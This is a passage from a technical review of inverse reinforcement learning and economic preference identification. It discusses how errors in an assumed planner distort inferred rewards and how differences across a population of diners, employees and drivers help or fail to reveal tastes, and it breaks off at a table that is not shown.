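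They introduced the optimal start to exclude the reversed reward, but reversal does not seem to explain the failure without it. If each of the ten runs had found either the true reward function or its negative, some scores would have been strongly positive and others strongly negative, and the uncertainties would have been much larger than the reported 1 to 5 points. Joint learning without an optimal start also got the same score for all twelve demonstrators, 2.6 with an uncertainty of 3.7. Perhaps the reward functions stayed close to their random starting values and the network adapted to them.

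### Why good predictions can come with a worthless reward

When the network did not start out optimal, joint learning recovered almost no reward, yet it predicted actions better than any other method. Training tests only whether the network and the reward function *together* reproduce the demonstrator's actions. A network that starts out optimal already plans to move towards squares with high numbers, but an untrained network may learn to treat −0.3 as the mark of a good square and 0.7 as the mark of a bad one. Its predictions will still be correct if the reward functions assign numbers in the same way.

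Problems arise when someone uses the reward function without its accompanying network. An assistant that gives these rewards to an optimal planner will go to the square marked 0.7. Training has found this relabelling of goals by itself. An untrained network can probably predict better because it is free to use the numbers in whatever way improves the fit.

The exact calculation of optimal planning had the opposite problem. For an optimal demonstrator, it recovered 98.1 percent of the reward but predicted only 25.7 percent of actions, when guessing among the five actions would get 20 percent right. This may be partly because several actions are often equally good, so a learner can know exactly where the demonstrator wants to go without knowing which action it will take. Someone who chose between these methods by how well they predict actions would therefore end up with one of the worst reward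 functions and reject the best.

The predictions were for new grids with different walls. Economists often want to recover preferences so that they can predict behaviour under new conditions. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that past behaviour alone could not show what a lower tax would do, so the researchers estimated consumers' preferences. They found that a lower car tax with a higher petrol tax would raise revenue, reduce emissions and make most citizens better off.

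The findings about revenue and emissions are forecasts of behaviour, which depend on both the planner and the reward function, while the finding that citizens would be better off depends on the reward function alone. In the gridworlds, a learner could forecast behaviour fairly well while its reward functions were worthless for judging welfare. The Danish study avoids this problem by assuming that consumers choose rationally, which fixes the planner.

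### The cost of an approximate planner

A neural network only approximates planning, which also limits how well it can recover rewards. For an optimal demonstrator, learning from known rewards scored 86.9, about 11 points below the exact calculation. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the planner, and recommend a compromise between learning everything from data and specifying particular biases.

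Their conclusion fits the results for noise-free demonstrators. The exact calculation averaged 96 and the learned planners at most 87, even though optimal planning was the wrong assumption for five of the six demonstrators. With noisy demonstrators, the exact calculation fell to 48 because it did not allow for their randomness, and the learned planners did much better. So the network's inaccuracy is a serious problem, but in this experiment a rigid assumption about noise was a larger one.

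### Biases that make goals easier to infer

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows that a bias can make a person's goals clearer if the observer knows exactly what the bias is. If someone always picks the dish she prefers, choosing cake over fruit reveals only that she prefers cake. If she instead follows the Boltzmann rule with α = 1, how often she mistakenly picks fruit reveals how strongly she prefers cake. She picks cake 73 percent of the time when it is worth 1 unit more than fruit, 88 percent when it is worth 2 more and 95 percent when it is worth 3 more.

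Chan and colleagues measure this with *mutual information*, the amount by which seeing the policy reduces an observer's uncertainty about the reward function. They prove that in some environments with one state, two actions and arbitrarily many possible reward functions, a Boltzmann policy identifies the reward function completely, while an optimal policy provides no information about it.

They also simulated a driver who merges into traffic and has one of four possible reward functions. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four. One who plans three or five steps ahead will swerve off the road to overtake if she cares enough about speed. An observer who knew the planning horizon gained 0.696 units of information about the reward function from the three-step driver, 0.562 from the five-step driver and 0.004 from the seven-step driver, out of a possible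 1.386.

In twenty small random environments, seven of the eight biases tested made behaviour more informative than optimal behaviour at some strength, given enough data. This compares optimal planning with each bias at its best strength, so it doesn't show that biases usually help.

None of this helps a learner who does not know the planner. Suppose the possible reward functions are all equally likely and come in pairs, each the negative of the other. Behaviour then reveals as much about the reward function when the planner always chooses the worst option as when it always chooses the best. A learner who confuses the two planners will draw the opposite of the correct conclusion.

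Less extreme mistakes about the planner also made the inferred rewards less accurate. When Chan and colleagues treated biased agents as Boltzmann-rational, their inferences were sometimes worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their initial beliefs. For example, a myopic agent walks to a small reward because a larger one lies beyond its horizon. An observer who assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational infers that the larger reward cannot be worth much more. Assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength, or mistaking one kind of myopia for another, usually gave better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality.

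### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

No model of how people plan will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the planner leads to a small error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give two answers in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure the error in the planner by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

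The negative result applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed planner and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible true planner that is almost identical to the assumed one but makes the squared error in the inferred reward more than half of its maximum. Under one reward function, this planner is much more likely than the assumed one to take the exact actions in the record, while the probabilities of all other actions are nearly unchanged. The two planners are still almost identical overall because the affected range of actions is so narrow. A real person's biases are unlikely to coincide with the data in this way.

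Their positive result excludes such constructions by requiring both planners to be *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate must never make her switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between the planners

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. If c is 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to an error of about 0.2.

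For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself:

average divergence ≤ 2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

This bound can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, it equals 100. If c is 1, this guarantees only that the squared error in the reward is at most 200. The squared error of a single parameter between −1 and 1 can never exceed 4, so the guarantee adds no information in this case.

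In simulations, however, Hong and colleagues found that larger errors in the planner led to only gradually larger errors in the reward. The simulated agents were myopic, overestimated their control over events or were still learning the task. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained one model to imitate all ten players, then tried to infer the position of the pad using planners that were partly optimal and partly like this model. The closer the planner was to the human model, the more accurate the inferred position was.

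This is encouraging, but the researchers knew where the pad was and what the players were trying to do. The goal also had only one unknown parameter, and every planner they tried was a mixture of competent play and actual human play. A learner in this experiment could not have concluded that people were trying to crash.

### A stricter standard

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask instead whether the inferred reward function has exactly the same best policies as the true one, or ranks all policies in exactly the same order. An observer who assumes optimal planning is guaranteed neither if the agent plans in any other way. An observer who assumes an entropy-regularised planner can be wrong about the weight on randomness and still get the whole ranking right, but any other error about the planner removes that guarantee.

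A requirement of exact agreement cannot distinguish small errors from large ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore use a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 for a reward function and its negative. At 0.5, they are nearly unrelated. The results are still severe:

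- If a small change in the reward function always causes only a small change in behaviour, as with the Boltzmann rule, then no limit on the error in the planner, however strict, can guarantee a distance below 1.
- If the observer uses a wrong discount factor, or wrong probabilities for the effects of actions, then no guarantee below 0.5 is possible for any of the standard planners, however small the mistake.

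A nearly indifferent person illustrates the first result. Someone who follows the Boltzmann rule with α = 1 and values cake 0.004 units more than fruit will choose cake 50.1 percent of the time. If a slight habit of reaching to the left reduces this to 49.9 percent, an observer who doesn't know about the habit will infer that the person prefers fruit by 0.004. The squared error, which Hong and colleagues use, is a negligible 0.000064, but the error is the largest possible by Skalse and Abate's measure.

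Each measure is reasonable for some values of α. If α is 1, she loses only 0.004 units when served the wrong dish. But if α is 0.004, the same 50.1 percent means that she values cake a whole unit more and chooses almost at random. An observer who is unsure how reliable people are cannot assume that someone who chooses both dishes about equally often has only a weak preference.

The result about discount factors comes from potential shaping, whose bonuses and penalties cancel only at the discount factor that the observer assumes. If the observer assumes 0.89 but the smoker's discount factor is 0.9, a penalty of 5 for getting a craving back leaves her with a loss of only 0.05. But these bonuses and penalties can be any size, and a penalty of 5,000 would leave a loss of 50, which would outweigh almost anything else she cares about.

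A learner that considers only modest or simple reward functions may therefore be safe. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that is rewarded for only a single move between states. A wrong discount factor does no harm there, because it cannot change which policies are best. But the agent's reward function must actually be of the kind the learner assumes, and the learner cannot check this from the agent's behaviour alone.

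Skalse and Abate conclude that researchers should use IRL cautiously when they want to know what people prefer. Their theorems describe how wrong an inference could be in the worst case, and the experiments by Hong and colleagues suggest that inferences are often much more accurate than that. The difference between the worst case and the typical case matters more than usual when many agents are assumed to share one planner. A wrong assumption about that planner affects every inference at once, while independent errors about each person would partly cancel.

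### Inferring a bias when the goal is known

More recent work has made progress on inferring biases by starting with known goals. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse et al., 2025) models drivers who cannot attend to everything. Before setting off, each driver chooses which objects to consider, weighing how much each choice would improve the drive against the effort of tracking more objects. A bias can shift this choice. For example, someone who learned to drive in California may tend to ignore ice.

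In a simple driving game, they simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and 125 drives for each. They could estimate biases about ice and traffic cones well, but not biases about parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that even a driver inclined to ignore parked cars usually pays attention to them, so the bias seldom affects how she drives. The method also recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads, using about 12 minutes of driving for each.

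They then asked whether ordinary IRL could explain a driver who ignores ice by supposing that she enjoys driving on it. The learner could add a reward for ice and another for ice between traffic cones, and could adjust the discount factor and the amount of noise, but it still fitted her behaviour poorly. The real driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted one crossed mainly the first, drove more erratically and sometimes missed the destination.

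So an observer can sometimes detect a wrong planner by its poor fit, which gives some support to the hope that biases leave a recognisable pattern. But a poor fit counts against the planner only if the observer is confident about the possible goals. A learner that could assign a separate reward to every action in every state could much more easily have attributed the driving to the driver's preferences. Banerjee and colleagues leave tests on human drivers and inferring goals and attentional biases together to future work.

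A planner may also change from one task to the next. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier methods for learning how people deviate from optimal behaviour assume that a person's policy stays fixed over time. A walker who has missed her destination three times may start to walk straight past the pond. If the learner assumes a single planner for all her walks, it may wrongly infer that she no longer likes ponds.

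## When both goals and ways of deciding differ

A shared goal or a shared planner narrows the possible explanations of a group's behaviour, but most groups of people share neither.

### How much people differ

Most of the variation in how people weigh money now against money later is within countries. *The globalizability of temporal discounting* compared these choices across countries and recorded anomalies, which are patterns that a constant discount factor doesn't predict. Differences between countries never explained more than 20 percent of the variance in people's scores. They explained between 2 and 8 percent for the anomalies, and the most for present bias, an extra preference for immediate rewards. Some of the remaining variation must be noise, since a few questions measure any one person crudely.

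*The persistence of cognitive biases in financial decisions across economic groups* tested 3,194 people for up to ten biases and found no significant differences between countries in how often people showed them. Grouping people by nationality would therefore do little to help a learner find people with the same planner.

People seem to differ in the kind of planner they have, as well as in the strength of particular biases. Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021) had subjects choose between pairs of lotteries and sorted them into three types. One type made up 38 percent of the subjects, and their choices mainly reflected a habit of misweighting probabilities.

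None of these studies observed a taste or a bias directly. A man might take 100 euros today over 110 next month, but prefer 110 euros in thirteen months to 100 in twelve. Researchers call this present bias because they treat the second choice as the better guide to what he wants. If they trusted the first choice instead, they would conclude that he is too patient about distant dates. And if he lives where prices rise quickly, taking the money today may be neither impatient nor biased.

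Country averages raise the same difficulty. *Universal time preference* combines many studies into one index of patience. Across 53 countries, the index correlates at 0.82 with a measure of patience and at 0.69 with a standard measure of freedom from present bias. Countries that score as patient therefore also tend to score as free of present bias, so it is hard to say how much of the difference between countries is taste and how much is error.

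### Inferring attention from a single menu

The strongest positive results come from economists, who usually begin by restricting how people can go wrong. In the main model of *Inferring Cognitive Heterogeneity from Aggregate Choices* (Dardanoni, Manzini and colleagues, 2020), people go wrong only by overlooking options. Each person notices up to some number γ of the n options on a menu. Every set of γ options is equally likely to be the one she notices, and she picks the best option in it. Someone who notices nothing takes a default, such as buying nothing.

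The probability that she picks the k-th best option is then

P(k | γ) = (n − k choose γ − 1) / (n choose γ)

The numerator counts the sets that contain option k and otherwise only worse options. The denominator counts all sets of γ options.

Suppose that everyone in a canteen prefers cake to fruit and fruit to yoghurt, and that 70 percent take cake, 20 percent fruit and 10 percent yoghurt. The observer can work upwards from the least popular dish:

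1. Only people who notice nothing but the yoghurt take it. They are a third of those who notice one dish, so 30 percent of the diners notice one dish.
2. Those diners also account for 10 of the 20 percent who take fruit. The other 10 percent notice fruit and yoghurt but not cake. They are a third of those who notice two dishes, so another 30 percent notice two.
3. The remaining 40 percent notice all three.

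Dardanoni and colleagues prove that this works for a menu of any size, because each step up the ranking adds only one unknown. The observer doesn't need to know the ranking in advance. As long as some people notice exactly two options, a better option is always more popular than a worse one, so the observer can infer the ranking from the shares.

In a special case of the model, each person has a probability ρ of noticing any given option. The share of people who take the best option is then the average of ρ, and subtracting the share who take the second best gives the average of ρ². If half the diners take the best dish and a quarter take the second best, the average of ρ² is 0.25, so everyone has a ρ of 0.5. If only 9 percent take the second best, the average of ρ² is 0.41 and the standard deviation of ρ is 0.4, as it would be if half the diners had a ρ of 0.9 and half had 0.1. With n options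 on the menu, the shares determine the averages of ρ, ρ² and so on up to ρⁿ. If ρ takes only L different values on a known grid, 2L options are enough to determine its distribution.

Differences between people matter in these calculations because the shares show how attention varies across the canteen. But the calculations also require every dish to be equally noticeable. If the cake is beside the till, 70 percent of people might take it because they saw nothing else, and its popularity would no longer be evidence that anyone likes it.

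If tastes differ too, the shares still determine the distribution of attention for almost all distributions of tastes, provided the observer knows how common each ranking is and tastes are unrelated to attention. An exception is a canteen where all six rankings of the three dishes are equally common, because each dish then gets the same share however attentive people are. Dardanoni and colleagues suggest finding out how common each ranking is by measuring tastes separately, for example in a laboratory where inattention has little effect. That measurement again needs an assumption about how people choose in the laboratory.

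### Two tastes and two levels of attention

Choices from a single menu are not enough to identify diners' tastes when the observer also doesn't know which dishes they notice. For example, a menu might have only cake and fruit, with some diners noticing both and the rest noticing just one, which is equally likely to be either. If 60 percent take cake, it could be that everyone notices both dishes and 60 percent prefer cake, that half notice only one dish and 70 percent prefer cake, or that 80 percent notice only one dish and everyone prefers cake.

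Observing the same people on three occasions can separate these explanations. Suppose 1,000 diners choose between cake and fruit, then between coffee and tea, then between soup and salad. Each time, the same 400 notice only one option and the other 600 notice both. On each occasion, 80 percent prefer the first option. The three choices can form eight patterns.

| First options chosen (cake, coffee, soup) | Number of such patterns | Diners per pattern who notice one option | Diners per pattern who notice both | Total per pattern |
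|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 50 | 307 | 357 |
| Two | 3 | 50 | 77 | 127 |
| One | 3 | 50 | 19 | 69 |
| None | 1 | 50 | 5 | 55 |

The observer sees only the last column. Inattentive diners choose evenly, so they add the same unknown number c to every pattern. Among attentive diners, the ratio of soup to salad should be the same whether they took coffee or tea. For those who took cake, this means

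(357 − c) / (127 − c) = (127 − c) / (69 − c)

Apart from rounding, c = 50. There are eight patterns, so 400 diners are inattentive. Subtracting 50 leaves a ratio of about 4 to 1, so 80 percent of attentive diners prefer soup. The observer can find the other tastes in the same way.

Dardanoni and colleagues derive this solution for two options and prove a general version for larger menus. If every level of attention occurs, joint choices on three occasions determine the distribution of attention for almost all distributions of tastes. They also determine how often each option holds each place in people's rankings, though not how common each complete ranking is. The data may not show which group has which level of attention, although in the canteen the inattentive group is recognisable because its choices are split evenly.

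Sampling error is a practical obstacle. With 1,000 diners, the closed-form solution for the share of inattentive people has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. An estimate that made full use of all eight patterns would be more precise.

A more basic difficulty is the assumption that, among people with the same level of attention, tastes on one occasion are unrelated to tastes on the next. Among these people, someone who likes cake must be no more likely than the others to like coffee. If instead all 1,000 diners noticed everything, but 400 of them belonged to a group whose tastes were evenly split on every occasion, the table would be exactly the same. The correlation between choices reveals two groups, but interpreting them as two levels of attention requires assuming that tastes don't create such correlations.

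### Identifying types of behaviour

The three-occasion method requires linking each person's choices across occasions, which is impossible with only separate totals for each occasion. Suppose everyone in two towns prefers either dessert to either drink. In the first town, half the people prefer cake to fruit and coffee to tea, and the other half prefer fruit to cake and tea to coffee. In the second town, the half who prefer cake prefer tea, and the half who prefer fruit prefer coffee. Every menu made from these four items produces the same totals in both towns. Telling the towns apart requires a record that links each person's choice of dessert to her choice of drink.

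*Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) shows that linked choices across enough menus always determine the distribution of preferences if people choose what they prefer. In *Mixture Choice Data*, Dardanoni, Manzini and colleagues (2023) extend the idea to people who differ in both preferences and other aspects of cognition, and show that suitable linked data identify the two together. They also cover more specialised models, including one in which people settle for an option above a varying threshold of acceptability.

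Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, ask how different people have to be for such methods to work. Their model has r types of people and n options, and the observed shares p satisfy

p = Mπ

where π lists how common each type is and each column of M gives the probabilities with which one type picks each option. The analyst knows only which entries of M are zero. For example, vegans never order steak.

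Their first theorem is that π is identifiable for almost all values of the other entries if and only if each type can be matched to a different option that that type sometimes picks. Suppose that vegans order only salad, vegetarians order salad or omelette, and everyone else orders salad, omelette or steak. Matching vegans to salad, vegetarians to omelette and the rest to steak satisfies the condition. If two types both ordered only salad, no such matching would exist, and it would be impossible to work out how common each of them is from any amount of data on this menu.

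The theorem establishes when the equation has a unique solution for π, assuming the probabilities in M are known. Those probabilities can't be determined from choices on a single menu. If 20 percent of orders are for steak, meat eaters could be 20 percent of customers and always order it, or 40 percent and order it half the time.

With three occasions, Kops and colleagues can recover the probabilities as well, as long as a person's type explains any correlation between her choices. For each occasion j, let v_j be a number such that any v_j types can be matched to different options. A sufficient condition is

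v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 2r + 2

For two types, two options on each occasion are enough. The seven unknowns are how common the first type is and how likely each type is to pick the first option on each of three occasions. The eight possible patterns of choices provide seven independent numbers. Two occasions would provide only three for five unknowns.

This result is impressive because the observer recovers the behaviour of each hidden type from anonymous totals. But that behaviour is a policy. In Koopmans's terms, identifying types completes only the first step, from observations to policies, and each policy still has as many decompositions as before. For example, the label "vegan" describes what someone doesn't order, so it would also fit a person who loves steak but is too squeamish to eat it.

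### Knowing less about attention

Economists have also asked what can still be identified without some of these assumptions. Epstein and Patel (2024), in *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved*, allow decision rules that do not maximise anything. If the analyst also knows nothing about which options each person considered, almost any choice shares fit some distribution of decision rules, and many distributions fit the same shares. They write that the attention models of Dardanoni and colleagues "severely restrict the distribution of decision rules".

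Between these extremes, an analyst can often put bounds on tastes. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) assumes only that people choose the best option from a set of at least some known size. If every diner notices at least two of the three desserts, nobody takes the one she likes least. So if 70 percent take cake, at most 30 percent rank it last. This holds regardless of which desserts are easiest to notice and whether tastes and attention are related.

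Other kinds of data can tighten the bounds. According to *Attention Overload* (2021), different combinations of tastes and attention can produce the same choices, but knowing the order in which people read the options can reveal which combination produced them. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) considers menus that depend on people's tastes, as when a food-delivery app shows customers the dishes it expects them to like. It uses data from several markets where menus are assigned in the same way but tastes differ, so variety among people is useful. It still assumes that each person picks the best dish on her menu.

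### People whose choices do not depend on the frame

In *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2020) use the fact that some people are harder to influence than others, and do not use a detailed model of attention. A *frame* is a feature of a decision that may change what people choose but not what they want, such as which option is the default.

Their main example is a large American health care and insurance firm that changed its pension plan in April 1998. Before the change, new employees had to sign up, and 49.1 percent did. Afterwards, the firm enrolled new employees automatically unless they opted out, and 85.9 percent stayed in. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

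- The default does not change whether an employee wants to be in the plan.
- Employees hired before and after the change would have behaved alike under the same default.
- An employee who would make the same choice under either default prefers what she chooses.
- The default never pushes anyone towards the opposite choice.

By the last assumption, the 49.1 percent who signed up would also have stayed in under automatic enrolment. Likewise, the 14.1 percent who opted out would not have signed up. These two groups are the consistent employees, and together they make up 63.2 percent. The share of them who prefer to be in the plan is

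0.491 / (0.491 + 0.141) = 0.777

The firm never observed anyone under both defaults, so this calculation depends on comparing different people.

The other 36.8 percent accept whichever default they are given. To infer what these employees want, Goldin and Reck need an assumption that links their preferences to those of the consistent employees. The simplest is *consistency independence*, which means that an employee's preference is unrelated to whether the default sways her. The table shows how much the inferred preferences depend on which assumption is used.

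| Assumed link between the two groups | Default followers who prefer the plan | All employees who prefer the plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| Preference is unrelated to consistency | 78% | 78% |
| Consistent employees are at least as likely to prefer the plan | 0–78% | 49–78% |
| Preference is unrelated to consistency among employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
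| Within such groups, employees follow the default when they have little at stake | 56% | 69% |

The data are evidence against the simplest link. In demographic groups where employees were more consistent, a larger share of the consistent employees preferred the plan. Goldin and Reck regard this as only suggestive evidence, since the relationship within each group could be the opposite, which comparisons between groups cannot rule out.

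Better evidence would come from something that makes people less susceptible to the default without changing what they want, such as more time to decide. Suppose 40 percent of an internet company's customers share their data when they have to opt in, and 65 percent when they have to opt out. By the same reasoning as before, 75 percent are consistent, including the 40 percent who prefer to share. Now suppose a clearer form makes 95 percent consistent, including 45 percent who prefer to share. Of the 20 percent of customers the form made consistent, a quarter prefer to share, compared with 53 percent of those who were consistent all along. This method directly reveals what some default followers want, as long as they prefer what they choose once the form is clear.

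That condition fails if people make the same mistake under every frame. An employee who never joins the plan because she can't resist spending her whole salary chooses consistently, and Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method would wrongly treat her choice as her preference.

The premise has some support in this case. Employees who were likely to leave within two years, and so lose the firm's contributions, disproportionately preferred not to join. That looks sensible, but only to an observer who already assumes that employees want money.

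### People who choose the worst option

All these methods use variation in the data to measure something about how people decide. We can see what that variation contributes to the inferred tastes by replacing the premise that people choose the best option they notice with the premise that they choose the worst one.

Suppose everyone in the canteen with three desserts prefers yoghurt to fruit and fruit to cake, but picks the dish they like least among those they notice. The 40 percent who notice everything take cake, as do two thirds of those who notice two dishes and a third of those who notice one. The shares for cake, fruit and yoghurt are again 70, 20 and 10 percent. The method would correctly infer how many dishes people notice, but it would reverse their order of preference.

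Linked choices on three occasions do not help. At least four explanations produce the same table for the 1,000 diners:

| Explanation | Diners who overlook options | Diners who prefer cake to fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive diners choose the better option | 40% | 80% |
| Attentive diners choose the worse option | 40% | 20% |
| Everyone has the same tastes, and attentive diners choose the worse option a fifth of the time | 40% | 100% |
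| Nobody overlooks anything, and there are two groups with different tastes | 0% | 68% |

The first three agree about attention because the inattentive diners choose evenly, whatever anyone likes. They differ on whether most diners would be glad to receive cake.

The pension calculation can be reversed too. If consistent employees always choose what they don't want, only 22.3 percent of them prefer to be in the plan. Under consistency independence, the same percentage would then apply to everyone who follows the default.

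If only some people in a population choose the worst option, they may form a visible group. With three types and enough options, we can use the theorem for three occasions to find a minority whose choices are roughly the opposite of everyone else's. Diversity helps here, because we couldn't find this minority from the totals alone. But the minority could have either unusual tastes or ordinary tastes and a perverse planner, as Carla could when she chose fruit.

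In these results, diversity lets us infer how many types there are, how common each one is and, within a given model, how much people notice. The direction of their tastes, meaning whether they like or dislike what they choose, comes from the premise. The premise is easy to accept in a canteen, because few people see a dish they like and deliberately take one they dislike.

It is much less safe for the smoker. Dardanoni and colleagues note that their framework can also describe one person who chooses repeatedly, so we can apply the two-option model to her evenings. If she wants to smoke, she notices only one option on 24 percent of evenings and overlooks the cigarettes on half of those, so she smokes on the observed 88 percent. If she wants to quit, she smokes only when refraining doesn't occur to her, which in this model can happen on at most half of all evenings. The model therefore rules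 out that she wants to quit, and adding other smokers to the data doesn't change that. An analyst could instead assume that cigarettes catch her attention more often than the option of refraining does, but then 88 percent would be compatible with either wish.

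## Learning a prior over goals from a population

An observer who knows how common each taste is among a canteen's diners can use that knowledge to interpret a newcomer's choices. Suppose that diners follow the Boltzmann rule with α = 1, and that on average they value cake 1.5 units more than fruit, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Felix, a newcomer, takes cake on two of his first five evenings. From those evenings alone, the observer would estimate that he prefers fruit by 0.4 units, with a standard error of 0.9. Combining this estimate with the population average, each weighted by its precision, gives 1.1 units in favour of cake, with a standard deviation of 0.4. If Felix kept to the same proportions for 500 evenings, his own choices would outweigh the population average, and the combined estimate would be 0.3 units in favour of fruit.

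The distribution of tastes that the observer applies to Felix is a *population prior*. Learning it from the other diners requires *hierarchical inference* over three levels: population parameters, reward functions and behaviour. The population parameters, such as the average taste and its spread, determine how common each reward function is. Each agent has a reward function from that population, and a planner turns it into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour and estimates the other two levels together by Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis before the data (the *prior*) by the probability of the data under that hypothesis (the *likelihood*, which depends on the planner). It then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the *posterior*.

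### Estimating the population and its members together

*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) applies this scheme both to one expert with many tasks and to many experts with different preferences. In its first model, every demonstrator follows the Boltzmann rule, and the reliability α varies between demonstrations according to a separate population distribution. A simple version of the algorithm samples many hypothetical populations and, from each one, draws a reward function and a reliability for every demonstration. It then gives more weight to the populations whose draws make the recorded actions more probable.

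This model does learn how random people's choices are, which is part of the planner. But it leaves out systematic errors, and α is always positive, which rules out people who tend to choose what they like least.

Rewards in this model are non-negative and add up to 1. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf say this constraint clearly separates the reward function from the reliability, but for a single choice like Anna's it only sets a lower limit on the reliability. Her log-odds of 2 fit a reliability of 2 with all the reward on cake just as well as a reliability of 20 with 0.55 on cake and 0.45 on fruit, so which explanation is more probable depends on the prior.

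Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf themselves call the Boltzmann form "rather awkward and hard to justify". Their second model starts from a belief about how much value demonstrators lose. For each possible loss, the observer keeps the reward functions under which the demonstrator would lose less than that amount, then averages over the possible losses. Kim and colleagues set a fixed limit on each demonstrator's loss, whereas this model puts a probability distribution on the limit.

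Suppose the smoker's two candidate reward functions are equally plausible beforehand. She loses 0.12 per evening if she wants to smoke and 0.88 if she wants to quit. If the limit follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2, the probability that she wants to quit is about 1 percent. With a mean of 1, it is 23 percent. No distribution can raise it above 50 percent, because any limit high enough to be consistent with wanting to quit is also consistent with wanting to smoke.

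In experiments with randomly generated environments, each task had one 50-step demonstration from a Boltzmann-rational agent. The hierarchical model's results improved as the number of tasks grew, while a model that assumed one reward function for all demonstrations slowly got worse.

### Sorting agents into an unknown number of groups

A population may also consist of distinct groups. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) infers the number of groups from the data using a *Dirichlet process*. Under this prior, each trajectory joins an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new one with probability proportional to a constant. All trajectories in a group share the same reward function. The algorithm alternates between moving trajectories to groups whose reward functions explain them better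 and adjusting each group's reward function to fit its members.

Suppose six diners belong to a group that values cake 2 units more than fruit, three belong to a group that values fruit 1 unit more than cake, and the constant is 1. Before a newcomer has chosen anything, the probability that she belongs to the fruit group is 30 percent. If she takes fruit once, that probability rises to 64 percent.

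Choi and Kim tested the method on three simulated drivers with different styles and three drives each. They measured the value lost by acting on the learned reward function. Learning from each drive separately lost 0.52 on average, and grouping the drives reduced this to about 0.35. An earlier clustering method needs a maximum number of groups in advance. It lost 0.89 with a maximum of six and 4.53 with a maximum of three, the correct number, because it often settled on a poor solution. Choi and Kim also used their method to group twelve games of *Mario Bros.* played by four players. It put only one game with the wrong player, although it split one player's games between two groups.

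One of the simulated drivers drove slowly and ran into other cars. Choi and Kim had programmed it to seek collisions, so the method was correct to infer a reward for colliding. But a driver who was trying to avoid collisions and misjudged distances could have produced the same data, and the method would have inferred the same reward function.

Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) reimplemented the approach in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*. On a ten-by-ten grid with two types of expert, it sorted the demonstrations perfectly by type, scoring 1 on a standard measure of agreement with the true groups. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL necessarily scored 0 because it puts all the demonstrations in one group. More seriously, it learns an average reward function that fits none of the experts well.

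### Learning where to start

Xu and colleagues use a neural network to infer rewards from images. Their method, MandRIL (short for Meta Reward and Intention Learning), stores what it learns about the population in the network's starting parameters, θ. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Pick some training tasks and divide each task's demonstrations into two sets.
2. Compute the maximum-entropy policy for the current reward function, and how often this policy would visit each state. (This is the entropy-regularised planner that most work on a shared reward also assumes.)
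3. Compare those visits with the first set of demonstrations. Adjust the parameters to raise the reward of states that the expert visits more often than the policy does, and to lower the reward of states that the expert visits less often.
4. Compute the maximum-entropy policy again for the adjusted reward function, and measure how improbable it makes the second set of demonstrations.
5. Change θ so that the adjusted reward functions would have predicted the second sets better.

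Write L₁ and L₂ for the prediction errors on the two sets, and η for the size of the adjustment in step 3. The method then looks for the θ that minimises the sum over tasks of

L₂(θ − η∇L₁(θ))

The adjustment inside the brackets is the *inner update*, and the change to θ is the *outer update*. Suppose a diner's reward function is a single number, the value of cake over fruit, and θ is 0. The planner then predicts that she takes cake half the time. If she takes cake every evening in the first set, the gap between observation and prediction is 0.5, and with η = 2 the inner update moves the value to 1, at which the planner predicts cake 73 percent of the time. If she takes cake on 90 percent of the evenings in the second set, the outer update raises θ, because a higher starting value would have given a better prediction.

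For linear models, making a few small adjustments from θ has the same effect as using a Gaussian prior centred on θ. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this only roughly describes what happens in a deep network.

The first test of MandRIL used maps where an agent had to reach one object, avoid two others and prefer some kinds of terrain. There were 161,700 possible combinations of objects. The learner saw demonstrations on one map and then had to use its reward function on another, with the same objects rearranged. MandRIL did much better than the alternatives with only a few demonstrations. From about 20 demonstrations onwards, learning from scratch did as well.

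The second test used simulated houses, with 1,004 training tasks and five demonstrations of each new task. The agent had to either walk to a target or fetch an object and carry it elsewhere. The table gives the percentage of successes.

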